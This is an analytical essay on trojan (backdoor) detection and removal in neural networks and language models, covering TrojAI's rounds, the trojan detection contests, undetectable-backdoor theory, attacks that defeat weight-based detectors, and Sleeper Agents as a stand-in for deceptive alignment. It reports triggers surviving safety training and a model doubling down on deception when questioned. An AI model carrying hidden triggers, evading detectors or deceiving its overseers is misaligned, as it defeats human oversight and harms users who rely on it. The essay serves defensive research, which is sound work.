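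Topic triggers remain a serious weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose trojan responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model found a connection to the trojan in only one of them. At that rate, a defender would need about 5,000 texts to get ten relevant ones, and would still have to recognize them among the rest.

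The paper's own method scores each text by how likely it is to be related to the hidden behavior. It found one text that was about Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so the text would not have activated the trojan. An analyst could still use it to decide where to look. For a topic trigger, finding the general subject may be more realistic than recovering an exact phrase.

AI agents may be able to do some of this investigation themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that frontier agents can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights, even though the attack studied changes very little of the model. An agent can follow up on whatever looks odd, while a TrojAI submission had to apply a procedure its developers had fixed in advance.

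It is less clear how these methods would fare against an attacker who has studied them. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of the trigger without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic of the weights and, when it works, ranks one of the trigger's tokens first. The researchers then tried two attacks designed to defeat it. The first reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models, and the second reduced it to 0 of 2 at every strength they tried. The triggers kept working every time. In the second attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the detector examines, but another token scored highest overall. A revised rule might use this, though attackers could then adapt to the revision.

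## The rounds on removing trojans

A buyer whose detector flags a probable trojan still has to decide what to do with the model. When IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, it added mitigation, partly because throwing away a model that was expensive to train is often impractical. Reese and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, that repair might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection.

Their evidence for this is *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). That paper mainly proves how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. It calls for defenses that don't depend on detection, but its own results on such defenses are mixed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), provides stronger evidence. It appeared that November, after both of TrojAI's mitigation rounds had begun, and the program's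 final report does not cite it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount.

The company can do this to any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as before. Unless the bank can break the signature scheme, it cannot find an application on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Seeing one customer's altered application would not help the bank make another.

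This guarantee covers a bank that can run the classifier but not look inside it. TrojAI's buyer has the weights and might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The paper therefore adds a method that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: one that passes the data through many random wave functions and learns only how to weight the results, and a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons.

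These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. For the wave-function model, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The stronger proof does not extend to the deep networks in TrojAI's rounds. The program also planted most of its trojans with poisoned data, and the paper suggests that backdoors made that way are probably detectable. The theory therefore doesn't explain the mistakes of TrojAI's detectors, but under its assumptions, no fast detector can catch every possible backdoor in every kind of model.

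A buyer could instead try to disable any backdoor without looking for it. The paper considers three ways, each with a serious gap. The company could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training with properly generated random numbers, but this takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it is much harder to arrange when the bank also relies on the company's expertise. The bank could train the classifier a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Or the bank could add random noise to each application to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the trigger is, because a company that expects the noise can choose a larger trigger.

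### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a way to remove trojans from a model without first checking for them, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. People wash their hands on the same principle, without checking for germs, because washing does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it answers a random 15% of questions wrongly. To find 7 + 8, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 7 + 40 and 8 − 40. The answers are 47 and 68, since −32 becomes 68 when only two digits count. The user then asks for 47 + 68 and gets 15. Each answer has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker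 who had sabotaged the answer to 7 + 8 would gain nothing, because the program never received that question.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, such as a price, if the true relationship is close to linear. The defender draws a straight line from the suspicious input, runs the model on two random points on it, and extends the trend back to the input. If the points lie 10 and 12 steps away and the model predicts 30 and 34, the prediction rises by 2 per step, so the value at the input is 30 − 10 × 2, or 10. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. An attacker may have sabotaged the model's predictions for this input and everything near it, which is enough to defeat a defense that only adds noise. But sabotaging the predictions at most of the random points would make the model visibly inaccurate.

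The process amplifies small errors. If the model predicts 34.1 instead of 34, the result is 9.5, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5. For the basic version of the method, the proof allows the error to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input features. With 100 features, a result accurate to within 1 requires a model accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

The model also has to be accurate on ordinary data, but a defender can check that with a small sample. The only security assumption is that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function or a shallow decision tree. An attacker who controls the model cannot change that pattern. But whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not such a simple function of its pixels, so the proofs offer no guarantee for the networks TrojAI tested. The paper calls its evidence for real-world repair preliminary.

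### Two rounds and a new score

In a mitigation round, NIST gave each team's software a model without saying whether it had a trojan. The software returned a repaired model and could add a step that screened or altered the inputs. NIST then ran the result on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe two tracks, one for any kind of method and one for methods that change only the weights.

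The first round, in June 2024, used image classifiers, and NIST released 288 of them for training. The October round used language models. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* lists only two public models, one clean and one trojaned, and 21 hidden ones. All were versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters or Gemma 2 with two billion. Each submission had one hour of computing time per model. The trojans had attack success rates of around 50%, 80% or 95%, so this round included the unreliable trojans that NIST had left out of its April detection round.

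The main score, fidelity, combines how much of the trojan the repair removed with how much of the model's ability it preserved:

fidelity = ( (A − A′) / A ) × ( C′ / C )

A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the accuracies on clean data. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. It has removed 0.76 / 0.95, or 80%, of the attack success rate and kept 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%, of the accuracy. Its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

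For a clean model the first factor is always 1, so the score is the share of accuracy the model keeps. For language models, the score on the MMLU exam replaces accuracy.

Very different repairs can score about 0.72. A method that doesn't reduce accuracy but leaves the trigger working 27% of the time gets roughly that score, and so does one that removes the trojan completely but cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.65. The first repaired model is still dangerous, and the second may be useless. Even in the original example, the trigger works 19% of the time, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

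### A best score close to doing nothing

The table gives the October round results that Reese and colleagues reproduce from the leaderboard. The attack success rates are averages over the trojaned models, and the exam scores are averages over all 21 models.

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
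| 3 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best fidelity was 0.52, but the triggers still worked 66% of the time in the repaired models. Much of the score came from the clean models. The separate averages for clean and trojaned models imply that nine of the 21 were clean, so software that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on nine models and 0 on 12, for an average of 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored lower than that.

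The best entry's average fidelity on the trojaned models was only 0.16 if it did no harm to the clean models, or about 0.20 if it lowered their exam scores by 5%.

For the last two entries, the trojans were harder to erase than the knowledge that made the models useful. Both entries reduced the models to the level of guessing on the exam, but the triggers still worked 41% and 58% of the time.

### Rejecting or cleaning the input

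Repair methods fall into three families, according to whether they reject suspicious inputs, clean the inputs, or correct the model.

SRI International's Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis, or PSMA, began as a way to reject inputs. It compares the classifier's internal values for a new image with its values for 300 reference images. A second network, which SRI trained on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned, decides whether to reject the image. In another version, the second network corrects the internal values so that the classifier gives the right label. The table shows the June round results for both versions and for a simple method that deletes weights.

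| Method | Attack success | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting internal values | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues report the last fidelity score as 0.94 in their text but 0.97 in their table. If about half the models were clean, the rest of the row fits 0.94 better, and deleting weights was hardly better than doing nothing.

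PSMA's result is far better than anything in the language model round, but SRI had hundreds of labeled classifiers to learn from. The method also depends on suitable reference images. In a separate test, using images from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean images from about 97% to between 90% and 91%. PSMA works alongside the classifier and leaves the trojan in its weights, so anyone who copies the model without PSMA also gets the trojan.

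Cleaning the input can be much simpler. For the June round, Boston University blurred each image slightly, reasoning that triggers tend to have fine detail and sharp edges that aren't needed to recognize ordinary objects. The team also tried removing the finest detail with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns. Either approach might weaken a small polygon, but blurring would barely change a sepia filter. Attackers have also designed triggers that alter only an image's coarse patterns.

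### Making a model forget

Correcting the model itself is the only approach that produces a file a buyer can use without extra software. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean data, but this may barely affect the trojan because training changes the weights in proportion to the model's error. If a network already assigns a 99% probability to the correct label for a stop sign, the error is only 0.01, and the weights hardly change.

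Selective Amnesia, or SEAM, by the Peraton and Indiana University team, gets around this by first making the network forget nearly everything:

1. It takes a small set of clean images and gives them random labels, so that a stop sign might become "yield" or "speed limit".
2. It trains the network on these wrong labels. The error for a mislabeled stop sign is now close to 1, about a hundred times as large as before. The network loses its ability to recognize signs, and the trojan is disrupted along with it.
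3. It trains the network again on a small set of clean images with correct labels. The network relearns the signs, but no image contains the yellow square, so nothing teaches it the trojan again.

The method can be used without knowing the trigger or even whether there is one, but it puts a clean model through the same disruption, and there is no proof that it works. Reese and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defenses on image and text tasks, but they don't give its scores in the mitigation rounds. The 2022 proof shows that a carefully built backdoor can survive further training, which is a reason for caution about this method.

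ETF-FT, from UC San Diego, replaces a classifier's last layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and trains the other layers on a small amount of clean data, which does not have to come from the original training set. When a large classifier trains for long enough, the weights for its classes tend to settle into a symmetrical arrangement in which every class is equally far from every other. Researchers call this neural collapse. With three classes, the weights are like three arrows 120 degrees apart. The San Diego team found that trojans disturb this symmetry, which fits its earlier finding that the weights for the attacker's target class are often unusually large.

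A buyer can also train a new model to imitate the suspect one, a technique called distillation that some TrojAI teams also used for detection. In both uses, the new model has little chance of copying the trojan if it learns only from ordinary inputs. In a related method, a teacher model guides the retraining of the suspect model itself on clean inputs, and 5% of the clean training data was enough to neutralize trojans. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media that distilling a large model into a smaller one was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers".

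Distillation is safe only if the buyer controls it. Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one, with success rates approaching 100%.

For large language models, even a little extra training can take more memory than a buyer has. SRI's Tele-LoRA avoids this by running the model on harmless sentences and using its internal values to predict a small LoRA correction. The predicting network has only 30,000 parameters, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. SRI trained it to make one Llama model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. It also helped a smaller Llama model and a Gemma model, neither of which was used in its training.

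### Why complete removal remains unsolved

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still described complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem. The program's methods could weaken a trojan, but none could guarantee that it was gone.

Part of the difficulty is that a buyer can't measure success the way NIST did. Calculating fidelity requires the trigger, which NIST knew because it had planted the trojans. A buyer who repairs a downloaded model can measure how much accuracy it lost, but not how often an unknown trigger still works. Finding one trigger and confirming that it no longer works would help, but the model might have another.

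Reese and colleagues suggest combining the families. A filter that needs little compute could set aside suspicious inputs while the model is in use, and developers could then correct the model with those inputs. This would give them real examples of the trigger, though only after an attacker had started using it.

Training against bad behavior can also hide a trojan. Reese and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which models misbehaved when they saw a signal, such as a prompt saying that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Adversarial training, which penalized the models for misbehaving on prompts designed to provoke them, sometimes taught them to recognize the real signal more precisely. Such a model would do better on later safety tests even though its trojan still worked.

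## Trojan detection outside the program

As TrojAI was closing, its program manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that the program had made "a massive scientific impact". He said that its teams had produced "a bit more than 150 publications" and that its data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoned models. Reese and colleagues write that the program helped turn trojans "from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern". If TrojAI made trojan detection a research category, as these statements suggest, its influence should be visible in the work of researchers IARPA didn't fund.

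### A field with two names

IARPA did not originate the problem or the word "trojan". *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks et al., 2023) traces the first attacks to papers from 2013 and 2017. Several detectors also predate IARPA's 2019 call.

The term "backdoor" also stayed in wide use. IARPA (2024) describes trojan attacks as "also called backdoor attacks", and Reese and colleagues begin their literature review with a "Backdoor Attack Overview". Recent detection papers such as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* use "backdoor" in their titles. If the program had created the field, "trojan" would probably have become the usual term.

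The 150 publications, counted by the person who ran the program, are its own output and average about 30 a year over five years. Bajcsy and Majurski counted 57 trojan-related papers from 2020, up from eight in 2017, so the funded teams may have written a good share of the early literature. But TrojAI's data can't explain most of that growth, because the first round's models appeared only in mid-2020. These numbers don't show how large the program's effect was. Measuring it would require counting papers by dataset or by term and estimating what researchers would have done anyway.

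### Reuse without program money

Outside groups tested their detectors on TrojAI's models, which is the clearest sign of the program's influence. Mirzaei and colleagues, who developed the TRODO detector, work in Switzerland, Iran and Japan, and the only funding they acknowledge is a Japanese research grant. They tested TRODO on their own benchmark and on six sets of TrojAI image models, including the rehearsal round. The table compares it with K-Arm, the Purdue group's trigger inversion method.

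| Models | K-Arm accuracy | TRODO accuracy | K-Arm seconds per model | TRODO seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO team's own benchmark | 65.0% | 90.7% | – | – |
| TrojAI rehearsal | 91.3% | 86.2% | 262 | 152 |
| TrojAI, June 2020 | 90.0% | 85.7% | 284 | 194 |
| TrojAI, August 2020 | 76.0% | 78.1% | 1,743 | 107 |
| TrojAI, December 2020 | 79.0% | 77.2% | 1,634 | 122 |
| TrojAI, February 2021 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 1,581 | 118 |

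TRODO scores 26 points higher than K-Arm on the TRODO team's own benchmark. On five sets of TrojAI models, it is always faster than K-Arm, but it is less accurate on three sets and only slightly more accurate on the other two. TRODO classified only 61.3% of models correctly in the September 2022 image round, for which the paper gives no K-Arm result.

Even this comparison may make TRODO look better than it is. The K-Arm figures for August 2020 are close to those Shen and colleagues reported for K-Arm without its screening step and symmetry check. With both included, K-Arm was more accurate and several times faster, though that test left out photo-filter triggers. Readers can compare the two sets of figures only because both groups used the same public models, which is a good argument for a shared benchmark.

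Reese's own example of reuse is less well supported. He told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had relied on TrojAI data for a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents. Black Hat's abstract for the talk, *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), describes demonstrations in simple settings and in a simulated Korean fusion reactor, and doesn't mention TrojAI. For the institute's paper on the same subject, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis trained two agents of their own and did not use the ones NIST had released.

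Their agents cross a small world with a river of lava, which Ashcraft and Karra had introduced in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021). Ashcraft belonged to TrojAI's test team at Johns Hopkins APL. The trigger is an extra row of three lava squares that forms a cross with the river, and an agent that has learned the trojan walks into the lava when it sees the cross. Lava squares appear in every episode, so a filter that removes unfamiliar objects would leave this trigger in place.

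The Turing team recorded the values of 64 of the agent's neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. For each neuron, they noted the range that covered the middle 96% of its values. Their detector counts how many neurons leave their usual range during a new episode and raises an alarm if there are too many. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. These results came from the best of 720 combinations of settings, and the test had only one trojaned agent, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on another agent.

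Vyas and colleagues discuss TrojAI mainly to explain why they took a different approach. TrojAI's detectors learn from hundreds of agents, and the user of a self-driving car lacks the resources to train that many. The Turing method needs only the suspect agent and some clean episodes. TrojAI still influenced this work through a setting that one of the program's testers had helped design.

### The 2022 challenge

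The closest copy of TrojAI's task was the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), which Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and other academic researchers ran at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, sponsored the challenge, which had a $50,000 prize pool. Mazeika and colleagues name TrojAI as a forerunner that had covered many kinds of models but, in their view, had not settled how hard it is to detect trojans designed to stay hidden.

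The main track resembled TrojAI's own task. Entrants received 1,000 labeled image networks, half of them trojaned, and had to identify the trojaned ones in two further sets of 1,000. The score was ROC-AUC, and there was a public leaderboard.

Unlike in TrojAI, entrants in the contest submitted predictions instead of software, up to five times a day in the first phase, according to *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the contest's page on CodaLab. They had the unlabeled networks on their own machines, and the rules allowed them to compare those networks with one another, which TrojAI's call had ruled out. The organizers banned entrants from training additional networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage, but relied partly on trust to enforce the ban.

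The contest drew 193 teams, 70 of which submitted entries, while Reese and colleagues admit that TrojAI attracted less outside involvement than they had hoped. One reason for the difference may be that uploading a list of predictions is much less work than packaging software to run unattended on a government server. The prize money presumably helped too. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 175 participants for the detection track.

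Entrants could also try to name the class a trojan targeted or, in a separate task, mark where its trigger sat in the picture. TrojAI's detection rounds did not score either task. Another track asked entrants to plant trojans that detectors would miss, and a final detection round used the resulting networks.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network trojaned? | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
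| Which class does the trojan target? | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the trigger? | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Is the network trojaned? (final round) | ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.603 |

Overlap here means the area that the predicted and real triggers share, divided by the total area the two cover. Two patches of equal size would score 28.4% if they shared about 44% of their area. Entrants could therefore tell almost perfectly whether a network had a trojan and what the trojan's target was, but could locate the trigger only roughly.

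Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still catch trojans that evade existing ones. They also take the results as a sign that it is hard to plant a trojan without leaving detectable traces in the weights, which would help defenders. The winning detection team, Exness, trained a simple model on basic statistics of each layer's weights, much as the International Computer Science Institute did in TrojAI.

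The contest suited this approach unusually well. The networks were trained on four standard image datasets, with one type of architecture for each, so there were about 250 labeled networks of each kind, five times what Huster and colleagues' weight method generally needed. A near-perfect score under these conditions is weak evidence that the approach would work for a buyer who has downloaded one network and has no labeled networks like it.

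The contest shows TrojAI's format spreading, but some of the leading entrants had also been working on TrojAI. A team named PurdueRutgers came second in both analysis tasks. Di Tang, whose entry tied for first in the final round, and Zihao Wang, a co-author of the contest paper, share their names with members of the Indiana University group that IARPA funded.

### From a verdict to the trigger itself

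The organizers moved to language models in 2023 and dropped the yes-or-no question of whether a model contains a trojan. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes two tracks, one on trojans and one on red teaming, or provoking a model into behavior its developers tried to prevent. The organizers wanted to bring the two research communities together.

Entrants in the trojan track knew that the model was trojaned. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The triggers looked like ordinary text. For example, a sentence about investing some income made the model produce a destructive computer command.

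The score was the average of two measures:

score = ( success rate + recall ) / 2

The success rate measures how closely the text produced by a proposed trigger matches the harmful output. Recall is the average, across the real triggers, of each one's similarity in wording to the closest proposed trigger. An entrant who had found the real triggers would score well on both.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won the track for the smaller model and could force every harmful output, as described in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). But no team's recall of the planted triggers exceeded 17%, and random text scores 14% to 16% through chance overlaps. A team with a 98% success rate at forcing the outputs and a recall of 16% would score 0.57 without having recovered any of the planted triggers.

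The models evidently responded to many phrases that nobody had planted. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at triggers they already knew to be real. In the smaller model used for the final test, the search stayed at only about a third of them. It moved from the rest to nearby phrases that worked better, so it had little chance of finding those triggers from other starting points.

The trojans may still have been detectable in TrojAI's sense. Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell that someone has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger, but the contest did not test whether entrants could detect tampering. They also point out that the entrants had the list of harmful outputs, sample triggers and the original model, which a real defender would lack.

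The leaderboards were fairly short. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reports placing seventh of 16 on the larger model and ninth of 26 on the smaller one.

A third contest, held in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, concerned chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training is an attacker, who adds a secret word to harmful requests and gives high ratings to answers that comply. The finished model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word.

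The organizers trained five versions of Llama 2 this way, each with its own secret string. For each model, entrants had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. Another model, which the organizers released, scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The total score across the five models was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the secret strings.

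Twelve valid entries competed for $7,000. The best scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the score for no string to the score for the planted strings. The second-placed entrant, Kryštof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another string except for its final exclamation mark. This is much better than any result from 2023, but the contest made it possible in a way that a real case might not.

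Both leading entries compared the five models with one another. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token, and training on a secret string changes the lists for the tokens in that string. All five models started from the same parent model and had different secret strings, so the tokens whose lists differed most between one model and the other four probably belonged to that model's string. The winning team used this comparison to narrow about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such models.

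For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced even more harmful answers. A buyer would also want to know about such a string, though TrojAI would have counted it as a natural weakness.

| | TrojAI detection rounds | 2022 challenge | 2023 challenge | 2024 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this model have a trojan? | The same, plus its target and the trigger's position | Which phrases produce these known outputs? | Which string makes this chatbot comply? |
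| Clean models in the test | Yes | Yes, for detection | No | No |
| Entrants submit | Software | Predictions | Phrases | Strings |
| Entrants have the tested models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Successive contests kept the hidden answers and public ranking but dropped the sealed test and the clean models. Without clean models, the two later contests could not produce false alarms, which had been a problem throughout TrojAI. Rando and colleagues cite the 2023 challenge as the precedent for their own. The program's influence had become indirect by then, although the sixth-place entrant was called "SRI-TrigInv", presumably after SRI International and trigger inversion.

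### Trojans as a stand-in for deception

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which came out a year before the first challenge, divides the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It places trojans under monitoring, in a part on hidden functions, with the heading "Backdoors". The next entry is about dangerous abilities that models pick up without anyone intending it.

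They recommend a competition in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, which the 2022 challenge then provided. They also suggest planting hidden functions in models to test whether detectors meant to find other things can find a flaw that is known to be there.

The Trojan Detection Challenge website took this further, calling trojans "the closest modern analogue" to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates until it is powerful enough to escape human control. TrojAI addressed a buyer's worry about sabotage, whereas a treacherous turn involves no saboteur and may surprise even the developer.

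*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an experiment in which planted triggers survived safety training, made this use of trojans widely known. For TrojAI, the result was about removing trojans, but many safety researchers read it as evidence about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends during training to share its developers' goals while having different ones. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) credits the experiment with moving that concern "from theory to practice".

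I think that overstates it. The researchers planted the hidden behavior themselves, so the experiment shows that such behavior can survive safety training, not that ordinary training would produce it.

A planted trigger is a good stand-in for self-taught deception only if a deceptive model would also behave well except on some rare cue, and if its deception would be about as hard to remove. In TrojAI's patch experiments, planted triggers worked far more reliably than weaknesses the networks had learned by themselves, so a self-taught behavior might be weaker and easier to train away. But if a model became deceptive because training rewarded deception, more training of the same kind might keep rewarding it, which would make the deception harder to remove.

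Later surveys differ in how closely they link the two. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the planted triggers alongside a finding by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Apollo reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned. The survey describes both as persistence, but repeating a lie later in a conversation is very different from keeping a behavior through retraining. *AI Deception* (2025) cites *Sleeper Agents* only on how hard it is to remove intentionally planted deception, and it classifies deliberate poisoning and deceptive alignment as separate sources of deception.

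The most careful objection comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which studies trojans as a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. It accepts that a deceptively aligned model resembles a trojaned one, since both act normally except on inputs that are rare in training. But in the game, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and this limit makes defense possible. Deceptive alignment has no such limit, and its form depends on the model's architecture and training data.

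TrojAI could train detectors on labeled examples because its test team knew which models it had trojaned. Nobody can assemble a similar set of models that became deceptive on their own without already having a way to identify them. The paper adds that learning-based defenses are unsatisfying here for another reason, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

A company that checks its own model does have one advantage over TrojAI's buyer, which is access to the training data and a full record of the training process. The paper suggests that this may be enough to find the trigger even in a model that hides it well. It also predicts that a trojan detection method will carry over to deception if it can detect how a model infers that it is in training.

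*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* questions a different assumption, about the linear probes that researchers use to look for deception in a model's internal activations. In one study, such probes identified strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with a ROC-AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. The probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it tells the user. A model that had come to regard a harmful goal as right would have no such conflict. Most of TrojAI's trojaned networks would also lack one, because a classifier that labels a stop sign "speed limit" when a yellow square is present is giving the answer it learned.

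## What a comparison with DARPA's AI programs shows

TrojAI's test models and contest format spread to researchers IARPA did not fund, possibly because IARPA had named a single concrete threat and could build a test around it. Other US research programs of the period also tried to make AI systems more trustworthy but started from broader or different targets. Three useful comparisons are DARPA's Explainable AI and GARD programs and SAILS, which IARPA presented on the same day as TrojAI.

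### A property, a class of attacks and a privacy problem

DARPA named its Explainable AI (XAI) program after a property it wanted AI systems to have. According to the program's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the most accurate models were often the hardest to explain. DARPA wanted models and interfaces that would help users understand a system's decisions and judge when to trust it. One intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate further. Such software often raises false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why it made each recommendation.

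For the first 18 months, each XAI team was to work on test problems it had proposed. For the next 30 months, all teams would work on the same problems, set by a government evaluator. People would do a task with the help of each system, and the evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) came out less than three months before the TrojAI call. It covered a broad class of attacks, including altered digital images, stickers on street signs and poisoned training data, against models that might process images, audio or video. DARPA said existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, so attackers kept finding ways around them. It therefore excluded research "solely focused on developing defenses to specific attacks". It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, whereas TrojAI's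 teams initially worked only on detection.

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) was about models that reveal their training data. IARPA named two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used for training. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of the data, such as a recognizable feature of someone's face. IARPA wanted defenses that would keep the model accurate and not slow it down much. *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (Intelligence Community News, 2018) includes the draft call, which gives a planned start of November 2019.

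The plan for SAILS looked a lot like TrojAI's. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) describes four six-month competition rounds, with teams delivering their defenses in software containers. The joint invitation in Intelligence Community News described planned tests against the best existing defenses, using published attacks.

| | TrojAI | XAI | GARD | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
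| Target | Hidden triggers in finished models | Explanations that help users | Attacks that make a model err | Leaks of training data |
| Who made the tests | Government-led test team | The teams, then a government evaluator | Government evaluator, using a contractor's testbed | Not stated |
| Score | Cross-entropy, later ROC-AUC | Model accuracy and usefulness of explanations | Accuracy recovered under attack | Comparison with the best existing defenses |
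| Schedule | 27 rounds | 3 evaluations in 4 years | 2 evaluations a year for 4 years | 4 rounds in 2 years |
| Could outsiders enter? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but others could use the testbed | Not mentioned |
| What was to remain | Public models, code and leaderboard | Software toolkits and a model of how explanations work | Testbed and library of attacks and defenses | Not stated |

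The comparison is uneven because the TrojAI column describes what happened and the other three describe plans. TrojAI's call for proposals did not mention its public leaderboard, so "Not mentioned" in the table does not mean outsiders never took part.

### From a named threat to a research direction

The case that naming a threat shaped the research has three steps:

1. A named threat lets the sponsor manufacture test cases with known answers.
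2. Known answers let the sponsor score the work blind and repeatedly.
3. Repeated scoring draws researchers toward the kinds of case that the sponsor can manufacture.

TrojAI fits the first part of this argument well, because the test team planted the triggers and so knew which models had them. But a sponsor doesn't need a named threat to have an answer key. For speech recognition, recordings with correct transcripts are enough. GARD's evaluator could apply any published attack to a labeled photograph of a stop sign, and the right answer would still be "stop sign".

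TrojAI was possible because its sponsor could plant trojans and so produce labeled examples of the threat. No sponsor could do this for deceptive alignment, even though it has a name and a fairly clear definition.

The answer key must also match the question the teams are given. A TrojAI detector estimated whether a model contained a planted trojan, and the test team knew whether it did. In SAILS, the evaluator could know whose data had gone into a model without knowing how well a defense protected those people.

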